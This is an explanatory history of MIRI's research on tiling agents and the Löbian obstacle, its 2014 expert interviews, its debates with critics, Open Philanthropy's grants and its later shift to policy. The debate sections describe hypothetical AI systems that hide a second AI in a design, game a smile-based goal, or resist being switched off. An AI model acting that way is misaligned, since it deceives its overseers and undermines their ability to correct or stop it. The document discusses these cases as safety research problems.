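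They also extended Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories from the December workshop, in which each agent can trust its successor about any claim that a finite calculation would expose if it were false. Even a claim about total utility over an endless future can meet this condition if rewards count for less the later they arrive and their total weight is finite. After enough steps, everything still to come is worth very little, so if one plan is worse than another, a finite calculation can show it, even on the most generous assumption about what comes later. Fallenstein and Soares stated, without giving the full proof, that agents that discount rewards this way can approve one successor after another without limit.

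The obstacle also affects Gödel machines, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that rewrite themselves only when they can prove that rewriting is better than not rewriting. A Gödel machine can't verify a successor that uses the same theory. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything and might happen to approve the best possible action, in which case no rewrite would be strictly better.

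Fallenstein and Soares defended their use of formal logic by arguing that an AI would probably need it to check a future version's source code. They also had evidence that probabilities alone don't solve the problem. Paul Christiano and others had designed a probabilistic system to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found that it suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

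### Causal graphs and Botworld

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) described one sort of world that could satisfy the abstract conditions in Fallenstein and Soares's theorem. Soares dated the report May, but MIRI (2014) didn't release it until 16 December.

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Soares's version, an agent is a point in the graph that turns its inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, and it builds a successor by setting the rule at another point. Soares first assumed that the agent can prove the new point will run the intended program. He then dropped this assumption because cosmic rays, unexpected failures or rival agents could spoil the attempt. The agent now has to prove only that the attempt is worth making, given the chance of failure.

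Soares pointed out that, with a few definitions, his proof becomes exactly the one he had published with Fallenstein. He still had to assume that the parent can prove its successor's theory sound, so the report makes no progress on the Löbian obstacle. It does add a concrete description of the worlds in which the rest of the argument works.

One such world is Botworld, Soares and Fallenstein's simulation in which robots move around a grid and can build other robots. Each robot's program runs on a processor that is part of the simulated world. Soares represented the simulation as a causal graph with a node for every square and robot at every time step, and more nodes for each tick of a robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove which program it will be running at the next step, whether it stays put or moves to a neighbouring square. It can prove the same about a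 robot it builds. Botworld therefore gave MIRI an example of self-modification simple enough to analyse completely, although a real machine would never know the rules of its world so exactly.

### When Löb's theorem helps

MIRI's other new paper in the June newsletter, "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem", used the same theorem to show how programs can cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One sensible program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays.

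When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. But if there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that both cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. The same step that lets these programs cooperate would make a tiling agent's safety proofs worthless, because the agent could prove that every action is safe.

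The result grew out of earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, which participants in the April 2013 workshop improved. It assumes programs that can search for proofs without limit, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch, who attended that workshop, extended the result to programs with limited resources in a paper that MIRI announced in 2016.

### Fourteen papers against ten

By its own count, MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with 10 in 2013. Seven of the 2013 items were very short reports from the December workshop, so substantial work probably increased by more than the difference in totals. But the 2014 count is also generous. It includes the brief note *Loudness*, Bensinger's blog posts on naturalized induction (counted as one "semi-technical" report), and an item describing a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had written up in July 2013. However,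 MIRI left out a few papers supporting its new technical agenda because it didn't announce them until 2015.

The numbers fit MIRI's reason for holding only one workshop, which was to spend more time writing, but they are a poor measure of progress on tiling. The year's main result on tiling for expected utility maximisers was that a promising condition didn't work.

### From logical induction to new tiling theorems

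A maximiser that can't predict its successor has to be uncertain about the result of a computation. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Christiano's "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", which MIRI announced alongside Yudkowsky's report in July 2014, was about reasoners that lack this knowledge. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more general approach called logical induction.

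As Demski and colleagues explained, logical induction relaxes a traditional test of rational belief. If somebody's probabilities break the usual laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that they will accept and are certain to lose money on. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has done a long calculation can always take money from somebody who hasn't. Logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, given limits on how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computing it needs. Such reasoners have some useful properties when they think about themselves, so they looked promising for tiling.

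A different approach was to study agents that understand the consequences of rewriting themselves. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), such an agent won't modify itself if it takes those consequences into account and judges the future by its current utility function, but an agent that maximises only its immediate reward at each step has a reason to change itself. The first result is reassuring about goals, but it doesn't address the part of the problem that logical induction was meant to help with.

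*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post from 2018, went back to that part. Its argument was that an expected utility maximiser would keep choosing maximisers as successors under four assumptions:

- The agent's estimate for "whatever action I take" equals its estimate for the action it really takes.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that it doesn't punish the agent for the way it reaches its decisions.
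- If another program would make a better move, the agent can work out what the move is and copy it.
- The agent trusts its own future beliefs about the matters in question.

The third assumption addresses the case of an agent that is rewarded for performing a dance but doesn't quite remember the steps. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a program that knows them. If it can compute that program's next step, it can dance just as well while keeping its own way of making decisions.

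The post's author acknowledged that the proof needs exact equalities, which logical inductors only approach in the limit. The author also acknowledged that the proof fails if the agent ever tries random actions to see what happens, but that without such experiments its estimates for untried actions may become meaningless. One commenter disputed the fourth assumption, and the author became less confident of it during the discussion. The next year, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant still described the results on Vingean reflection as limited to simple decision procedures, such as an agent that looks for any option above a set threshold.

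Demski and colleagues returned to maximisers in 2025, with agents that use updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary maximiser refuses. Before the toss, it would rewrite itself to pay if it could, so it doesn't tile. An updateless agent already pays on heads and has no need to rewrite itself.

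In one version of the theory, an agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. This agent tiles almost trivially, because if only outward behaviour affects the outcome, rewriting itself can't be better than behaving as the rewritten agent would from the start. But the difficulty was how an agent could trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee, which this agent never has to do.

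The other version decides about one situation at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is wiped before the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, although pressing green both times would earn more. Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems of this sort. They could then sketch a proof that it sees no advantage in rewriting itself, even though it knows only the rule its later self will use, not what that self will decide.

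The other assumptions are also demanding. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not set off further rewrites. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it could have picked for itself. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This assumption rules out something very like the optimizer's curse, which spoiled the candidate condition in 2014. An agent under the curse should expect the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

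A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about the value of its later choice. If the error is at most ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, rewriting itself can look at most ε better than not rewriting. For an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error shrinks to zero. The main version of the argument still assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent. One way to avoid this assumption is to require the agent to explore, but exploration is what made the 2018 proof fail.

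Researchers disagree about whether the original logic-based approach is still worth pursuing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two new logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. One participant in the discussion of *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

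Nobody has yet proved a tiling theorem for a maximiser with realistic limits on its computing power. Logical induction is only part of what is needed, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early beliefs more than most agents do. It is also unclear what should count as an "observation" when an agent learns something just by thinking for longer. Learning from experience is limited too, because an average error that shrinks to zero is reassuring if the agent can tolerate some mistakes along the way, but a single bad rewrite of itself might be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect that even the most realistic theorems will have to restrict such rewrites, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of permanently changing itself.

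## Why did MIRI publish so many interviews, and what did its critics say?

MIRI chose its mathematical problems by guessing what advanced AI would be like and how it might go wrong. It had no advanced AI to test those guesses on, but it could ask experts in neighbouring fields and argue with people who thought its plan was mistaken. Muehlhauser did a lot of both in the winter of 2013–14 and published the results on MIRI's blog.

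### The interviews

In February 2014, in the strategy part of MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser said he hoped to use the interviews to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree with them, learn facts that affected its plans, get to know researchers who might one day help, and explain MIRI's views one piece at a time. Interviews also took less staff time than written analyses. Each took a few hours, while a short analysis for the blog took between 5 and 25 hours and a long one up to 60. MIRI had published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and Muehlhauser planned at least four a month for 2014. MIRI published 54 that year, an average of four and a half a month.

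The subjects varied widely. The nine interviews Muehlhauser listed in the March newsletter covered space colonisation, voting methods, America's response to biological threats and safety-critical software. The May issue reported twelve more, and the interviews he posted that spring included one on mobile robots and one on quantum Bayesianism, an interpretation of quantum physics.

Gerwin Klein's interview, which MIRI (2014) posted on 11 February, was closer to MIRI's concerns. Klein led research on formal methods at NICTA, Australia's national centre for computing research. He and his colleagues had built seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, on which everything else depends), and had proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. Smaller programs are easier to prove things about, and Klein told Muehlhauser that seL4 was very small compared with an ordinary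 kernel such as Linux, which has a few million lines of code.

Klein also told MIRI that truly autonomous systems seemed a long way off, and that nobody could make a system safe if its behaviour were truly unexpected. The second point was awkward for MIRI, because its work on tiling agents was about trusting machines whose particular actions nobody can predict.

Robert Constable, a computer scientist at Cornell University, talked about correct-by-construction programming, in which the programmer develops the program and its proof together. By contrast, Klein's team had to keep updating its proof for almost a decade as the design and the code changed. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, talked about research tactics, a practical subject for an institute that was trying to start a new field. In May, MIRI published *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), an interview with an engineer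 at NASA's Ames research centre who worked on checking air traffic control software.

It's hard to say how much MIRI learned from the interviews. Muehlhauser's example of testing an assumption was a 2013 interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett, who agreed with a MIRI post arguing that proofs make software safer without guaranteeing safety. Morrisett also said that redesigning a system nearly always gives better security than adding protection afterwards. Muehlhauser counted the interview as only weak confirmation, which seems right, because asking an expert whether he agrees with a post isn't a very demanding test. Muehlhauser thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to find evidence that would double the odds on a single strategic question.

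Muehlhauser was more encouraged by mid-March, when he told supporters that he had been immersing himself in "AI safety engineering", the work of people who write software that drives trains and flies planes, and who prove that the vehicles won't collide under certain conditions. None he had met expected fully autonomous systems to behave well by default. They all knew how hard it is to turn what people intuitively want into precise requirements, and thought that a very safe system has to be designed for safety from the beginning. Almost none of them were thinking about machines smarter than people, though he hoped some would. Their agreement carries some weight, but people whose job is to prevent accidents would be expected to hold these views, and it is little evidence of whether MIRI had picked the right mathematics.

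MIRI cut back the series in mid-2014. In its review of that year, MIRI cited "apparent diminishing returns" and said it had begun nearly all of the year's interviews in 2013 or early 2014. The decision also fits Muehlhauser's written remark in February that research of this kind usually changed MIRI's views only slightly.

### Three conversations with critics

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics on 27 October 2013. They were Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. On 13 January MIRI (2014) published a summary of twelve disagreements along with the 62-page edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky talked to Karnofsky again on 16 January,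 and Muehlhauser talked to Steinhardt on 21 January.

Karnofsky's main objection was that MIRI was starting too early. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for anyone to manage without better tools, such as an AI that works like Google Maps, suggesting a plan and explaining it but leaving people to carry it out. Once researchers had such an AI to examine, they could study the problems of Friendly AI through experiments instead of theory alone.

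Yudkowsky replied that AI might advance too fast to leave time for this, and that an AI clever enough to help might not be safe to use. If people asked it to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria, the design might include the beginnings of a second AI, because a second AI would also help cure malaria. That part might appear in the plans as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too long for anyone to follow, and people might build it anyway.

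Amodei thought they could catch this by asking the AI what would happen after they built the facility, since its forecast would look very different with a second AI around. Yudkowsky said the forecast might stop after a year if somebody had limited how far ahead the AI could look, thinking this made it safer. Steinhardt found that a strange objection. But they found that much of the argument depended on how hard it would be to make an AI's inner workings understandable to people. Amodei called this the linchpin. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because this part was easier. He wasn't optimistic, because he thought AI researchers looked first for methods that worked and only afterwards tried to understand them.

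Steinhardt also doubted that MIRI should rely on logic, because he thought logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees under the conditions they cover. A machine that passes 1,000 trials will very probably pass another of exactly the same kind, but if it becomes superintelligent, it will have options that it never had in any trial. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy because this is the only way it can get them to smile. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it no longer needs to make people happy.

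Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI that couldn't tell happiness from a smile would be too badly made to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell the difference, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal, because all they knew about that goal was that the AI had behaved well so far. An AI can learn that its beliefs are false when its predictions fail, but it can't learn that its goal is wrong this way, because no fact about the world contradicts a goal.

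I find that a good answer to the objection about smiles, but it doesn't show that logic is the remedy.

In January, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that computer scientists were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. Finding a formal requirement that matches what people actually want was much harder, and few people worked on it because they saw no good way to begin.

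The two sides were closer on whether engineers have to design an AI for safety from the start. Yudkowsky would have accepted a vision system that learned from data as one part of a Friendly AI, as long as its programmers understood the learning algorithm fairly well. A black box that nobody understood made him much more nervous. He wanted the most rigour in the parts that make decisions or rewrite the system. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a project they can add it. Muehlhauser suggested to Steinhardt in January that an AI could copy seL4, with unverified software around a fairly small core that engineers verify completely. He guessed that in a couple of decades the core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. He even thought that program synthesis (generating programs automatically from a specification) might be more likely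 to help than MIRI's work on decision theory, though he wasn't sure.

### What the Löbian obstacle was for

Before the October conversation, Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI saw the Löbian obstacle as a real barrier to building safe AI, though he admitted that he had only skimmed the tiling paper. Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might never come up in a real AI, or might have a simple solution that nobody had thought of. He valued it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on and gave them a way to start studying how a machine can reason about itself. He was puzzled that he had such trouble explaining this.

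So critics could not refute MIRI just by showing that real machines would never meet the obstacle. But Yudkowsky's explanation also weakened the case for the work. If the obstacle was mainly a good exercise, somebody had to argue that the lessons would carry over to real machines, and Yudkowsky conceded that they might not. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn what its user wants when nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky had a list of problems like that, but he said none was as well defined.

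They also worked together on designing an agent that has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that regularly checks an input and halts when the input is 1. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine running the agent and didn't change the agent's goals. An agent whose goal is to build the tallest possible stack of blocks will build a shorter one if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Steinhardt came to see the difficulty, but he thought researchers would have to solve several other problems first. MIRI worked on the problem anyway and published a paper about it, "Corrigibility", later in 2014.

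### Who should do the work, and how to explain it

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for a small team that Yudkowsky had personally trained, and that it needed a whole academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like that idea better if he could picture a world where everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had learned how to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

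He also doubted that academics would do the work well. People who proposed ideas for Friendly AI hardly ever tried to break them, he said, while computer security researchers routinely attack their own designs. His critics thought this was circular, because hardly anybody had worked seriously on Friendly AI, and a few casual suggestions were poor evidence of what good academics could do. Karnofsky thought academics' one real weakness was that they didn't choose problems by importance, and that if they took up Friendly AI for any reason, they would do it well.

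Amodei and Steinhardt thought a plain English description of a problem would be enough to get academics started, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of each problem before anyone else could take it over. The 2013 workshops give his view some support, since the newcomers did less work on the problems afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. But that might also be because MIRI explained the problems badly.

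Steinhardt made that complaint in January, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published the next month. He said that much of Yudkowsky's writing wasn't clear or concise, and that it was good at winning people over to a view, which sceptical researchers don't necessarily want. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky had a different idea of clarity, in which readers should feel the truth of a conclusion in their bones. But he largely accepted the complaint. In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, he gave this conversation as an example of what he kept hearing from good researchers, and wrote that he had long thought style mattered a lot.

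Steinhardt advised talking about avoiding unacceptable errors in software that people increasingly rely on, and leaving out superintelligence. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, but he thought AI safety was really important. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar and agreed that it would appeal to more researchers. But the workshops had made him worry that people who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something close to Friendly AI that turned out to be useless for it.

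They also disagreed about forecasts. Muehlhauser was frustrated by AI researchers who told him that human-level AI was 300 years away and then admitted they had hardly thought about it. Steinhardt defended them, arguing that a researcher who can see the next basic problem will work on it whether AI is 30 or 100 years away. Muehlhauser replied that someone who really expected AI to take more than 150 years should perhaps work on preventing pandemics instead.

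According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), held on 16 January, Karnofsky thought that people have a poor record of planning for the far future but a good record of simply doing useful things. He complained that many people put existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) ahead of everything else without checking whether others were neglecting them. Yudkowsky agreed. But Karnofsky also guessed that these risks were neglected, and said there was not nearly enough funding for work on them.

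### Open Philanthropy's money and doubts

Two and a half years later, Karnofsky had money to give. He was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in detail. MIRI sent what it considered its best results from the previous 18 months:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself
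- "Optimal Predictors", an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor
- the result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

All but the first are about how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to settle. None of the papers from 2013 or 2014 was on the list. Open Philanthropy had asked for newer work, partly to judge MIRI's recent hires and partly because Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser, had worked on some of the older results.

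Steinhardt and Amodei were also advisers, as was the AI researcher Christopher Olah. Two of the four advisers read each of the first four papers, and seven professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer and former MIRI research associate, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The reviewers therefore included two of MIRI's old critics and people who had worked with it.

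Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda was less likely to reduce the risks than other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The reviewers found most of the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one was impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's. The output as a whole looked like what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

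MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that is right, the low marks are weaker evidence than they seem. But that is also a convenient belief for a research institute, and Open Philanthropy could not find a better way to check.

One donor to MIRI that year, who knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. The donor argued that much of MIRI's achievement was in stating the problems precisely, and that the solutions may not be very hard after that. It is also easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. The donor could believe that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented Oxford students, but thought the wording suggested a much lower standard.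 The donor still agreed that some of MIRI's writing was unclear, and was not convinced that its agenda was what AI safety needed.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its verdict, wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values years before most others did. It also worried that MIRI's odd and undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser something similar in 2014.

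The next grant was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records an October 2017 grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It was still sceptical of most of its advisers' arguments, but it now had more reason to think that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had already made several other grants in the field. One enthusiastic review is thin evidence for that much money, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant to another lab on that basis alone.

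In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records another $7,703,750. The four grants total about $14.6 million. Both times, Open Philanthropy said it saw much the same arguments for and against as before.

### From mathematics to policy

In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda to run alongside its mathematical one. The new agenda focused on safety in AI systems developed from the machine learning of the time. MIRI says it put most of its effort from 2017 to 2020 into new alignment research that involved much more engineering, and then spent several years looking for another direction.

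MIRI settled on a strategy that had little to do with mathematics. Malo Bourgon, its programme manager in 2013 and by then its chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. He saw some hope in the public reaction to ChatGPT, because governments had begun to discuss the danger. MIRI's priorities were now, in order, an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explaining the danger to a broad audience, and research.

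MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first issue since July 2022, described the change to supporters. In May, MIRI (2024) set out its communications plans in more detail. It was again putting outreach ahead of mathematics, reversing the priority it had set in 2013.

In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a forum user, that MIRI had a new team working on technical questions of AI governance and still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". That month MIRI (2024) reported that it had enough money in reserve for about two years, until roughly the end of 2026, and was unsure how easily it could raise more.
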